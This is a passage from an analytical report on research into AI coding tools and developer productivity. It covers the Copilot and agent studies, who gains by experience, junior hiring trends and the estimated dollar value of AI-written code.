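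The elasticity of 0.25 comes from a rough calibration. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and present the exercise as suggestive. They fit two parameters to five numbers, assume both are the same at every stage, and hold human effort fixed at the later stages.

A more serious problem appears in their own placebo results. Docker, the packaging tool without AI that they used to check for busy periods, produces a similar decline:

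| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | starting value | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 12% |

Demirer and colleagues write that the placebo effects, which come from Docker, are much smaller than those of AI tools at every stage. That is true for interactive agents, but Docker's effects on files, pull requests and releases are larger than those of autocomplete. Docker may make developers more productive, but it does not write code for them. Effects can therefore shrink from lines to releases without any AI, perhaps because lines of code vary a lot from week to week while the number of releases hardly changes. Since the elasticity comes from the autocomplete numbers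 alone, it may be weak evidence about AI. The case for a bottleneck rests more on the agent results, where the placebo effects are small by comparison.

Data from app stores also suggest that more code has not meant much more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps combined received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have had time to find them.

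### Why is the autocomplete figure ten times larger?

The 36% effect for autocomplete is ten times the Complexity Science Hub study's 3.6%, even though this is the fairest comparison, since both results come from before agents existed and both count commits.

Part of the difference comes from the least active developers. Autocomplete raised commits by 85% in the least active quarter, who had made about one a week, and by 21% to 26% in the other three quarters. A second commit in a week counts as a 100% gain for someone who usually makes one. Daniotti et al.'s regression depends more on people who publish code regularly, so about 21% is the better comparison. Autocomplete users made about 3.5 more commits a week, which is also roughly a fifth of their earlier average.

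Busy periods probably account for another part of the difference. If they explained all of the 23% rise in commits that remained months after people started using Docker, the effect of autocomplete would shrink from 36% to 13%. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments by Cui and colleagues to support their larger figure, but commits in those experiments also rose by about 13%.

The two studies also estimate different effects. Demirer and colleagues estimate the whole effect of adopting Copilot, including help with single lines that the classifier would miss, but they don't know what share of the code Copilot wrote. Daniotti and colleagues estimate the effect of a 29% share of AI-written code, and they capture only part of that effect because their measure is noisy.

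Together, these differences could explain the gap. If the true effect of adopting autocomplete was 13% and adopters went from no AI to an AI share of 50%, the gain at a 29% share would be about 7.5%. If measurement error then reduced the estimate by about half, as in the earlier example with a window of eight functions, the GitHub regression would yield 3.9%. The 50% is a guess, and the 13% is at the low end of the range consistent with Demirer and colleagues' results. But none of the steps is far-fetched, so the tenfold difference does not mean that one of the studies must be wrong.

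### After December 2024

The gap between the effect of agents and the 3.6% estimate is too large to explain in the same way. Even at an AI share of 100%, the GitHub regression implies a gain of only about 13%. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, or 86% after subtracting the full Docker effect. An agent can run tests, fix what fails and change many files at once, all of which a developer with a chatbot had to do by hand. A function written by an agent in 2026 may therefore save much more time than one copied from ChatGPT in 2024, even though both add the same amount to the AI share.

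The gain per function also depends on the model behind the tool. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits stabilized in mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in November. Copilot's first users in 2022 showed no such rise, and Copilot's model did not change during the months studied. The 3.6% estimate is best read as a result for the chatbots and autocomplete tools of its time. Neither the 29% share nor the gain at that share can be assumed to hold in 2026.

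Agents now produce a visible part of public code. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of public commits on GitHub. By 22 December 2025, about 143,000 people had used Codex to open 2.6 million public pull requests, and Copilot's autonomous agent had opened another 694,000. These counts are too low because developers often commit an agent's work under their own name. Agents' share of lines is probably higher than their share of commits, since lines of code rose much faster than commits when people adopted agents.

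Even so, Python and Java developers in the mid-2026 JetBrains survey attributed roughly half of their code to agents, far more than 5%. That survey came later, covered every agent and asked professionals about their code at work. The 5% figure covers one tool and everyone who publishes on GitHub, including people who don't use AI. The true share on public GitHub in 2026 is probably between the two, but measuring it would require a classifier retrained on code from current agents.

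## Do other studies find that experience decides who gains?

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether experience decides who gains, and few of them measure the difference precisely. A field experiment at Microsoft found some evidence of larger gains for newer staff. A second study of GitHub found, like Daniotti et al., that senior developers gain more in coding. However, a trial with only experienced developers found that AI slowed them down. US employers have advertised fewer junior software jobs relative to senior ones since ChatGPT appeared, but hiring data do not show who becomes more productive.

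### Newer and longer-serving staff at Microsoft

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers. The experiments covered 4,867 developers and ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot only completed code. Developers who adopted it finished 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. According to the abstract, less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it.

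The claim about experience rests on Microsoft alone, because only there could the researchers see hire dates and job levels. In September 2022 the company emailed an invitation to about half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median time with the company, a confidential figure somewhere between two and four years, and then separately by job level. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting Copilot:

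| Outcome | Short tenure | Long tenure | p-value of difference | Junior level | Senior level | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 39% | 13% | 0.21 | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Commits | 27% | 8% | 0.28 | 21% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Builds (attempts to compile the program) | 35% | 9% | 0.26 | 29% | 13% | 0.47 |

All six comparisons favour the less experienced group, but none is statistically significant. For commits, a difference of 19 points with a p-value of 0.28 implies a standard error of about 18 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 15 points in favour of long-serving staff to 53 points in favour of newer ones. The advantage of about 6 points for senior developers in the GitHub data lies within this interval, so the Microsoft experiment does not contradict the Complexity Science Hub study.

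In an appendix, Cui and colleagues report a version of the split by tenure that is statistically significant. It covers the first 29 weeks and compares all invited developers with all uninvited ones, whether or not they signed up. Invited developers with short tenure completed 15% more pull requests than uninvited developers with similar tenure, while those with long tenure completed 5% fewer.

These figures are hard to take at face value, because few people used Copilot for most of that period. Across all Microsoft developers, the invitation raised pull requests by 3.9% and adoption raised them by 22.2%, which implies that the invitation increased average adoption by only about 18 percentage points. At that rate, each additional adopter would have to produce over 80% more to raise a whole group's output by 15%. It is also hard to see how an optional tool could make long-serving developers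 produce less.

Code review might explain the second puzzle. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of the developers by team, so invited senior developers often had junior colleagues who were invited too. If those juniors submitted more pull requests, the seniors had more to review and less time for their own work. Chance could also explain it. The groups differed somewhat from the start, with juniors making up 61% of the invited developers and 55% of the rest.

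Some of the difference between the groups also reflects how much they used Copilot. The analysis counts anyone who ever tried it as an adopter, and long-serving developers more often gave it up after the first month. Their lower figures may therefore come from people who stopped using the tool, and so be weak evidence of its effect on long-serving developers who keep using it.

### Two studies of open-source developers

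Daniotti et al. support their explanation of why senior developers gain by citing Hoffmann et al., who found that open-source developers shifted from project management to coding once they had Copilot. But Ye lists the same study among those that find larger gains for juniors. Both readings can be correct, since a group can shift towards coding on average while its less experienced members gain most. If so, the study is poor support for the idea that the gain grows with experience.

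The range of experience in Hoffmann's sample is also narrow. According to Ye, the developers' average tenure was just under two years (706 days), and the maximum was just under four (1,420 days). That maximum is strangely low for people who work on GitHub's most popular projects, so the count may start later than their first activity on the site. If it doesn't, the most senior developers in Hoffmann's sample would probably be juniors in Ye's, where average tenure is over seven years.

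Ye's study is the closest match to the Complexity Science Hub result. Ye scored programming languages by how much AI could help with them, then scored each developer by the languages they had used before Copilot's launch in June 2022. The study did not observe who used Copilot. Ye compared the top-scoring quarter of developers with the rest, before and after the launch, and defined seniors as those with above-median tenure on GitHub. The launch raised coding activity by about 9.2% more for high-scoring seniors than for high-scoring juniors.

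Python is one of the languages that AI helps with most, and demand for Python work grew with the AI boom. That growth could raise activity among high-scoring developers even if they never used Copilot. It would create a gap between seniors and juniors only if companies gave the new AI projects mainly to seniors, which some may well have done.

The ranking reverses for the value of new projects. Ye values a project by the stock market's reaction when a company releases it. Among high-scoring teams, those made up entirely of juniors created projects worth 14% more. Each senior on a five-person team reduced that gain by about 12 percentage points, so one senior removed most of it. This result deserves less confidence than the one on coding activity because share prices move for many reasons on the day a company publishes code.

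### Experienced developers who slowed down

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) tested how AI affected the speed of 16 developers working on large open-source projects they already knew. They randomly assigned 246 real tasks, allowing AI on 136 and forbidding it on 110. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

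Everyone in the trial was experienced, so it can't show whether juniors would have done better. Within the group, AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew better. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were about ten years old with over a million lines of code. Developers said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Becker and colleagues warn that a sample this small can't support firm conclusions about any one cause. They also consider a large speedup possible on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

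The slowdown and the 6.2% gain for senior developers on GitHub could both be true of the same person, because one study measured time and the other counted commits. With AI, METR's developers wrote 47% more lines of code on tasks expected to take the same time, so a count of lines would have shown a large gain even though the work took longer. Commits don't rise in step with lines, but they may rise for similar reasons, for instance if AI encourages people to add unplanned features.

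The slowdown may not have lasted. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, this time with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they cover more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

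METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

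The second trial gives little support to the idea that familiarity with a large, old project caused the original slowdown. METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI should have helped more if that were the cause, but their estimated speedup was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals overlap too much to settle the matter, and the two groups may have held back different tasks.

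Developers seem to have some idea of where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Part of the apparent effect of experience could therefore come from choosing the right tasks.

### Coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that use Cursor's coding agent. According to a summary on Plushcap, they merged 39% more pull requests after the agent arrived. That figure describes whole organisations. The result on experience concerns how often developers accepted the agent's code, and the acceptance rate was 6% higher for each standard deviation of work experience. More experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before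 asking it for code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

At Microsoft, by contrast, long-serving developers accepted a slightly smaller share of Copilot's suggestions than newer ones did (24.3% against 25.4%), though the difference could easily be chance. The results may differ because the tools do. Autocomplete offers the next few lines, which an experienced developer may already have in mind. An agent needs a clear description of a whole task, which someone who knows the system well can write better. But acceptance is weak evidence of a gain, because people may accept code either because it is good or because they didn't check it closely.

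Knowing the task may matter more than working as a programmer. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Sensemaker, novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for people with intermediate to expert knowledge. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had at least partial success 89% of the time, and people in other jobs 88%. An accountant who knows what a correct reconciliation looks like can apparently direct an agent about as well as a programmer.

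These success rates don't show who gains from AI, because they don't include how often people would have succeeded without it. Suppose novices would have succeeded in 10% of those sessions without AI and experts in 85%. AI would then have added 67 percentage points for novices and only about 6 for experts, even though experts succeeded more often.

Experience with AI tools is distinct from programming experience. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains in the value of their work. The respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using coding agents for only seven months. Practice may increase the gains, or people who gain little may stop using the tools. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them, so self-reported gains need independent confirmation.

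| Study | Design | Sample | Meaning of experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | Same developers over time | 100,097 US developers on GitHub | Years on GitHub | At a 29% AI share, 6.2% more commits for seniors; no significant change for early-career developers |
| Cui and colleagues | Random invitations to use Copilot | 1,746 Microsoft developers | Years at the company, or job level | Commits up 27% with short tenure and 8% with long; difference not significant |
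| Hoffmann and colleagues | Natural experiment with access to Copilot | Developers on popular open-source projects | Tenure, at most about four years | More coding, less project management |
| Ye | Natural experiment with Copilot's launch | Developers on US public companies' open-source projects | Above-median tenure on GitHub | Coding up 9.2% more for seniors; projects worth 14% more from all-junior teams |
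| Becker and colleagues | Tasks assigned at random | 16 developers, 246 tasks | All experienced, with five years on their project on average | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR, second trial | Tasks assigned at random | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | All experienced, with a median of ten years | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones; neither significant |
| Sarkar | Comparison of organisations using an agent | Organisations using Cursor | Work experience | Acceptance of agent code 6% higher per standard deviation |
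| Anthropic | Comparison of sessions | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions | Knowledge of the task | At least partial success in 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of the others |

### Why can the results conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as experienced. A developer might have programmed for twenty years, joined Microsoft last year in a senior role and opened a GitHub account the same week. Cui and colleagues would put her in both the short-tenure and senior-level groups. Daniotti et al. and Ye would treat her as a newcomer. METR would call her experienced, although she lacks the long familiarity with one project that its first group of developers had.

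How well developers know a project might explain why several of the results differ. A new employee at Microsoft doesn't know the company's code, so Copilot can fill in patterns that a colleague of ten years would type from memory. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down. Someone with an old GitHub account may be a skilled programmer who often starts on unfamiliar projects. If AI helps most when a good programmer works on unfamiliar code, experienced GitHub users could gain even though the developers in METR's first trial didn't.

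Researchers could use the project-level file in the study's replication archive to test whether familiarity with a project matters. They could compare a senior developer's work on a project she has contributed to for years with her work on one she has just joined. If familiarity matters, her commits should increase more on the newer project as her AI share rises. Researchers would still have to separate this effect from the burst of activity at the start of any project.

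Prior activity differs from experience, since a senior manager may have decades of experience and rarely write code. Cui and colleagues split developers at Microsoft by their earlier output. With Copilot, the less productive half made 28% more commits and the more productive half made 14% more, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

Who checks the code may also matter. At a large company, a reviewer, often a more senior colleague, catches some of the AI's mistakes in a junior's code, while a beginner working alone on GitHub has to find them all. Juniors could gain at Microsoft and not on GitHub even if seniors are better at checking in both places, as Daniotti et al. suggest. Part of the juniors' gain at Microsoft would then come at the expense of their reviewers' time, and the team as a whole would gain less than the juniors' measured gain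 implies.

The two studies that find larger coding gains for seniors both analyze public code, measure experience by tenure on GitHub and lack random assignment, any of which could explain the pattern. The study with random assignment that compares juniors and seniors is too imprecise to show which group gains more. This evidence does not justify applying the finding that early-career developers on GitHub gain nothing significant to junior employees.

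### Will career ladders change?

Daniotti et al. write that the gap between seniors and juniors creates "large uncertainties" about future career and learning paths. Their data cover code rather than careers, so evidence of an effect on careers has to come from other studies. If AI makes seniors more productive and does little for juniors, employers have a reason to hire more seniors and fewer juniors.

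In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, US advertisements for junior software jobs fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones, according to Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*. They used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States, and counted a job as junior if it required up to three years of experience and as senior if it required four or more. The relative fall was smaller in other computing and mathematical jobs, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

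The drop began almost immediately, before many companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Westby and colleagues respond that rewriting an advertisement is quicker and cheaper than rebuilding a team. But technology companies were also laying people off in late 2022, after heavy hiring during the pandemic, and rising interest rates made expansion more expensive. The comparison with mechanical engineers removes changes that affected both professions, but not a slump in technology hiring that affected beginners most.

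Junior advertisements can fall by 14% relative to senior ones without any jobs disappearing. When an employer raises the requirement in an advertisement from three years of experience to four, the advertisement moves from the junior count to the senior count. Starting from 1,000 advertisements of each kind, 75 such changes leave 925 junior and 1,075 senior ones, which lowers the ratio by 14%. Westby and colleagues found that experience requirements rose mainly within the same job titles, so some of the drop probably happened this way, though it still leaves fewer openings for graduates looking for a first job.

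In the remaining junior advertisements, employers asked more often for problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but did not shift towards specialist AI skills. Junior hiring fell relative to senior hiring mainly in larger companies and larger labour markets.

None of this shows who becomes more productive. Suppose a company needs 100 routine tasks done each month and employs ten juniors, who each do ten. If AI makes each junior 25% more productive, they can each do 12.5 tasks, and the company needs only eight juniors, 20% fewer than before. A company where AI helps only the seniors might cut junior hiring just as much. Westby and colleagues assume that AI helps juniors more, the opposite of what Daniotti et al. found, and still predict fewer junior jobs.

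Employers may also avoid juniors because AI makes their ability harder to judge. Anyone can now submit code that looks competent, though this matters less for a senior with a long record. Ye matched GitHub accounts to LinkedIn profiles and found that juniors with high AI scores were 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, juniors with more innovative projects tended to rise in rank, while those who mainly wrote code tended to fall. Ye found no such effect for moves within a company, where managers already know their staff. This fits the idea that outside employers now place less weight on ordinary code, although the more innovative juniors may have been stronger candidates in other ways.

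The longer-term concern is that junior developers will learn less. Senior developers can give an agent the small repairs they used to give a junior, and juniors can ask AI for the answer before they have struggled with the problem themselves. In an essay for Brookings, a US think tank, the author warns that the next generation of experts will be delayed if people lose the conditions in which they build expertise. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial gives this some support, since programmers who learned a Python library with an AI assistant did worse on a quiz afterwards. But the trial covered only one session, so it doesn't show whether people catch up with practice, or whether they learn other useful skills by directing and checking AI.

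A shortage of senior developers would take years to appear, because the juniors whom companies didn't hire in 2023 would only now be gaining seniority. GitHub data could give an earlier warning. By 2028, people who joined GitHub just before ChatGPT's release and people who joined just after will both have around five years of tenure. The later group should gain noticeably less from AI if senior developers benefit from it because they learned to program without it, and almost as much if years of practice matter more.

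## What is the extra code worth in dollars?

Daniotti et al. estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was adding $23 billion to $38 billion worth of code a year in the United States. They estimated how much the country spends on labour for coding, then multiplied that by the 3.6% increase in commits. The result depends on assumptions about private code, prices and what an extra commit is worth. Under other assumptions, their estimates range from $4 billion to $167 billion.

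### The coding wage bill

Job titles are a poor guide to how much the United States spends on coding. Software developers spend part of their day in meetings, and many people who write code, such as statisticians, are not programmers by title. The authors therefore estimated coding time in about 900 occupations:

coding wage bill = sum over occupations of (average pay × number of workers × share of working time spent coding)

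To find the share of time spent coding, they multiplied the share of working time that goes to each task by the share of that task that is coding, then added up the tasks. The appendix to the study's first version describes the sources:

- **Pay and employment** come from wage statistics published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) or, in a second calculation, from the American Community Survey, a household survey that covers 1% of the population.
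- **Time on each task** comes from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It lists around 20 tasks per occupation and records how often workers do each one, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".
- **The coding share of each task** comes from Llama 3.3, an open language model, which rated about 17,000 tasks.

O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. In one of two methods, the researchers weighted each frequency by the approximate number of times a year it represents, such as 240 for a daily task and 480 for one done several times a day. They then treated each task's share of the total weight as its share of working time.

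Take an invented occupation with 100,000 data analysts who earn $100,000 each, or $10 billion in total:

| Task | Frequency | Weight | Share of time | Coding share of task | Coding as share of all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write programs to analyse data | Daily | 240 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Answer requests for figures | Several times daily | 480 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Write up results | Daily | 240 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

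Coding takes up 32.5% of the analysts' time, so the occupation adds $3.25 billion to the coding wage bill.

This method assumes that all tasks take equally long each time they are done. If the analysts actually spend five hours of an eight-hour day writing programs, two answering requests and one writing up results, coding would take up about 61% of their time and the occupation would add $6.1 billion. In their other method, the authors assigned a fixed part of the working day to each frequency, such as half the day to hourly tasks. The two methods gave almost the same totals, but both start from the same frequencies, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures time well.

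### Llama's ratings

The ratings matter more than the choice between the two methods. The authors gave Llama three different sets of instructions, and the first version's appendix reports the resulting totals for 2023, in billions of dollars:

| Llama's instructions | With BLS pay data | With the American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 641–647 | 734–746 |
| Score from 0 to 5, with a percentage range for each score | 440–443 | 528–533 |
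| Percentage of time, with worked examples | 466–468 | 526–527 |

The American Community Survey gives higher totals mainly because it includes self-employed people. The 1-to-5 scale adds roughly $200 billion because of tasks that involve little or no coding. For example, Llama gave "locate underground services, such as pipes or wires" a score of 2, which converts to 12.5% of the time. With the other two sets of instructions, the same task came out at about 5%. Even that seems high for checking the ground before digging, and such small errors add up across millions of workers.

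The researchers compared the results with O\*NET's ratings of how important programming skill is in each occupation and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.80. This suggests that the method ranks occupations sensibly, but a method that doubled every estimate of coding time would have the same correlations.

The published article uses updated inputs. Its replication archive, *Data from*, contains a newer release of O\*NET, BLS wage tables for 2024 and a set of random salary draws for measuring uncertainty. The draws can show how much uncertainty about pay affects the estimate, but not whether Llama's ratings are right.

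### Does the bill include benefits?

The published coding wage bill is $637 billion to $1,063 billion, well above the first version's totals, most likely because Daniotti et al. added benefits such as health insurance and pensions. They write of "labor costs" and cite a BLS report on what employers spend on wages and benefits.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. Benefits make up roughly 30% of US employers' labour costs, so adding them means multiplying wages by about 1.43. That raises the first version's lowest total from $440 billion to $630 billion and its highest from $746 billion to $1,067 billion, both within about 1% of the published figures. The newer wage tables must have changed the totals a little too, so the match is partly luck.

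Including benefits is reasonable, because an employer who needs less labour saves on benefits as well as wages. But it means that Xiangnan Feng was probably wrong to describe the bill as money spent "in wages" in the Complexity Science Hub press release. If only wages are counted, the 3.6% gain would be worth about $16 billion to $27 billion.

The top of the published range probably still depends on the 1-to-5 scale. Without it, the highest total in the first version would be $533 billion. Adding benefits would raise that to about $760 billion, making the 3.6% gain worth at most about $27 billion instead of $38 billion.

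### From the wage bill to the value of AI

The authors' main estimate is the wage bill times the gain in commits:

- lower end: $637 billion × 3.6% = $22.9 billion
- upper end: $1,063 billion × 3.6% = $38.3 billion

This calculation leaves out the 29% AI share because the 3.6% already reflects it. The result is an annual rate at the end of 2024. The value for 2024 as a whole would be lower because AI use rose during the year.

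Daniotti et al. also give two alternatives:

| Assumption | Gain | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| All code gains as much as public Python | 3.6% | $23–38 billion |
| Only Python gains | 3.6% on about 17% of code | $4–6 billion |
| Gains follow the experiments | 6.0–15.7% | $38–167 billion |

The 17% is Python's share of activity on GitHub, according to GitHut, a site that tracks programming language use there. Python's share of the wage bill could differ, because programmers earn more in some languages than in others and companies keep much of their code off public GitHub.

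The last row's range is so wide because its low end combines the smallest gain with the smallest wage bill, and its high end combines the largest gain with the largest bill. The experiments suit this calculation in one respect, because they measured time saved on coding tasks and the wage bill covers only coding time.

Commits match the bill less well because they also take time for planning, discussion and reading other people's code, most of which the bill leaves out. If developers made 3.6% more commits in the same total hours, the gain should apply to all the labour behind a commit, and the estimate of $23 billion to $38 billion would be too low on this count.

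The range in the main estimate reflects only the uncertainty in the wage bill. The first version's standard error was about 0.4 percentage points at a 29% AI share. If the published estimate is equally precise, the gain could plausibly be between 2.8% and 4.4%, which would widen the range to $18 billion to $47 billion. This wider range still doesn't account for any bias from developers using more AI when they are busy.

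### Why the estimate more than doubled

In the first version, the authors put the value at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion. They used a gain of 2.4% and a wage bill of $400 billion to $600 billion. Both numbers rose before publication:

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| First version | $9.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Growth due to the larger gain in commits | × 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| Growth due to the larger wage bill | × 1.59 | × 1.77 |
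| Published article | $22.9 billion | $38.3 billion |

The larger wage bill therefore accounts for slightly more of the increase than the larger gain in commits. The bill seems to have grown mostly because it now includes benefits. The rest of its growth arises because the first version's range of $400 billion to $600 billion was lower than the $440 billion to $746 billion in its own appendix.

Both versions describe the end of 2024, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more valuable between June 2025 and January 2026. Much of the difference comes from what the authors counted as labour cost.

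### Does public Python represent other code?

Applying the 3.6% to all US coding is valid only if developers of private code use AI about as much as developers of public Python and gain about as much from it.

Daniotti et al. defend the first assumption by noting that their 29% is close to the shares of AI-written code claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. But both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to use them heavily and to advertise that use. The news reports cited for these shares are from April and May 2025, several months after the GitHub data end, and AI use was growing quickly at the time. The reports also cover only how much code AI writes, so they are not evidence that the companies' output rose by 3.6%.

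Other companies may have been slower. Anthropic analysed 500,000 coding-related interactions with its models and found that traditional enterprises lagged behind nimbler organisations in adopting its coding agent. Banks, hospitals and government departments also employ many people who code, and some of these institutions restrict which outside tools may process confidential material. If AI wrote only 15% of private code, and the gain shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall to about $12–20 billion.

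The paper's other argument is that most commercial software builds on open-source code. That is a good reason to study open-source code, but it doesn't show that a programmer at an insurance company uses AI in the same way as somebody who publishes a Python package.

The value also depends on the programming language. Language models are trained on a great deal of Python, and they may help less with languages that are rare in public code. The study's estimate of $4 billion to $6 billion assumes that developers who use other languages gain nothing. That is almost certainly too pessimistic, since the published article cites experiments that found gains in other languages. If those developers gained half as much as Python developers, the value would be about $13 billion to $22 billion.

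The estimate could be higher because senior developers gain more and earn more. The 3.6% gain is an average over developers on GitHub, but a dollar estimate should weight developers by pay. If seniors, who gain 6.2%, received 70% of the wages paid for coding and others gained nothing, the pay-weighted average gain would be 4.3%, worth about $28 billion to $46 billion.

Finally, the wage bill includes people who code only occasionally, such as online merchants. Many of them probably never use GitHub, and the study has no data on them. AI might help them more than it helps professionals, because it can write scripts they couldn't write themselves, or they might gain nothing because they can't spot its mistakes.

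### Is 3.6% more code worth 3.6% more?

Daniotti et al. state that their calculation assumes the extra commits "reflect valuable code contributions". It also assumes that an extra commit is worth as much as an average one.

Demirer and colleagues give reason to doubt that. In their study, autocomplete raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%. If the value of software rose in proportion to releases, and the same ratio held for the tools in the Complexity Science Hub study, the estimate of $23 billion to $38 billion would shrink to about $6 billion to $11 billion. Demirer and colleagues also found no rise in the early use of new programs in app stores.

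However, counting releases may understate the gain. A release with ten improvements counts the same as one with five, though it is worth more. Demirer and colleagues also note that their data do not cover software that companies write for themselves, such as a bank's new fraud check, or sell to other businesses, which probably accounts for much of the coding wage bill.

Labour cost is also an imperfect measure of value. An employer who pays $1,000 for a piece of code presumably expects it to be worth at least that much. Open-source code can be worth many times its cost because anyone can use it without paying. But developers usually do the most valuable work first, so the work they add when AI saves them time may be worth less than what they were already doing.

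### Time saved is not the same as value created

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, explains how much the time saved by a language model can differ from the value of that saving. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up tasks that people would not otherwise spend time on. For example, ChatGPT might take five minutes to produce a literature review that would have taken eight hours by hand. If the user would have skipped the review without ChatGPT, the time saved overstates what they gained.

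The same can happen with code. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for a script that draws a chart. The script takes ten minutes with AI and would have taken four hours by hand, but she would have been willing to spend half an hour on it at most. An estimate based on the labour cost of writing it by hand would value the script at four hours of her pay. Her real gain is twenty minutes' pay, which is the half hour she would have given up minus the ten minutes she spent.

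How much this matters for the total depends on the size of the speedup and on how easily people can switch to the tasks that AI makes faster. Cunningham uses a standard formula from economics:

output with AI / output without AI = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *β*^(*ε* − 1)]^(1/(*ε* − 1))

Here *s* is the share of time that the faster tasks took before AI, *β* (beta) is how many times faster they become, and *ε* (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution. When *ε* is 0, the tasks have value only in fixed proportions, as with a function and its test. When *ε* is high, people can replace the other tasks with more of the faster ones and still produce something useful.

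The formula can be applied to the two trials behind the authors' higher range. Suppose that the tasks AI helps with took 29% of coding time before AI. The time savings of 21% in the Google trial and about 55% in the laboratory trial make those tasks 1.27 and 2.22 times as fast. The total gain in output would then be:

| Elasticity of substitution | Google trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 6.5% | 19% |
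| 1 (time shares stay the same) | 7.1% | 26% |
| 2 (easy to switch) | 7.7% | 35% |

The elasticity hardly changes the result for the smaller speedup but nearly doubles it for the larger one. More generally, Cunningham points out that simply multiplying time share by speedup works well when the speedup is small or affects nearly all tasks. The study's calculation is therefore more reliable at the lower end of the experimental range than at the upper end.

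The gains in this table are larger than the authors' 6.0% and 15.7% because the authors' figures measure time saved, not increases in output. The table assumes that the tasks AI speeds up already took 29% of coding time before AI, so it doesn't show that the authors' upper limit is too low. If AI also led people to take on tasks they used to skip, as in Cunningham's example, that share was smaller before AI and the gain would be smaller.

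Coding agents have made this problem worse, because they can do in minutes what used to take a day. Multiplying the hours an agent appears to save by a developer's hourly pay could now overstate the value by a large factor.

### What if the price of code falls?

Daniotti et al. hold the price of code constant in their main calculation. But if AI makes code cheaper to produce, competition may push the price down. They point out that this would save buyers money and reduce the profits of the developers who sell code. They adjusted for this in the supplement and found that it mostly changes the upper end of their range.

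Suppose, for example, that a company buys 100 functions at $100 each, and AI cuts the cost of producing them by 10%. If the price stays at $100, the developers keep the $1,000 saving. If the price falls to $90, the buyer gets it instead. The total gain so far is $1,000 either way.

At $90, the buyer may also order more. If each 1% fall in price raises orders by 1%, the buyer orders about 10 extra functions. These are worth between $90 and $100 each to the buyer, so they bring an average benefit of about $5 each, or $50 in total. The extra orders therefore add only 5% to the original gain when costs fall by 10%, and would add 0.5% if costs fell by 1%.

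Falling prices can also reduce the estimate. If developers turn their saved time into more code, buyers may want the extra code only at a lower price. The table applies both cases to the range from the experiments:

| Assumption about prices | Lower end (6.0% gain) | Upper end (15.7% gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays the same | $38 billion | $167 billion |
| Code gets cheaper, and orders rise 1% for each 1% fall in price | $39 billion | $180 billion |
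| Developers produce more, and orders rise only 0.5% for each 1% fall in price | $36 billion | $141 billion |

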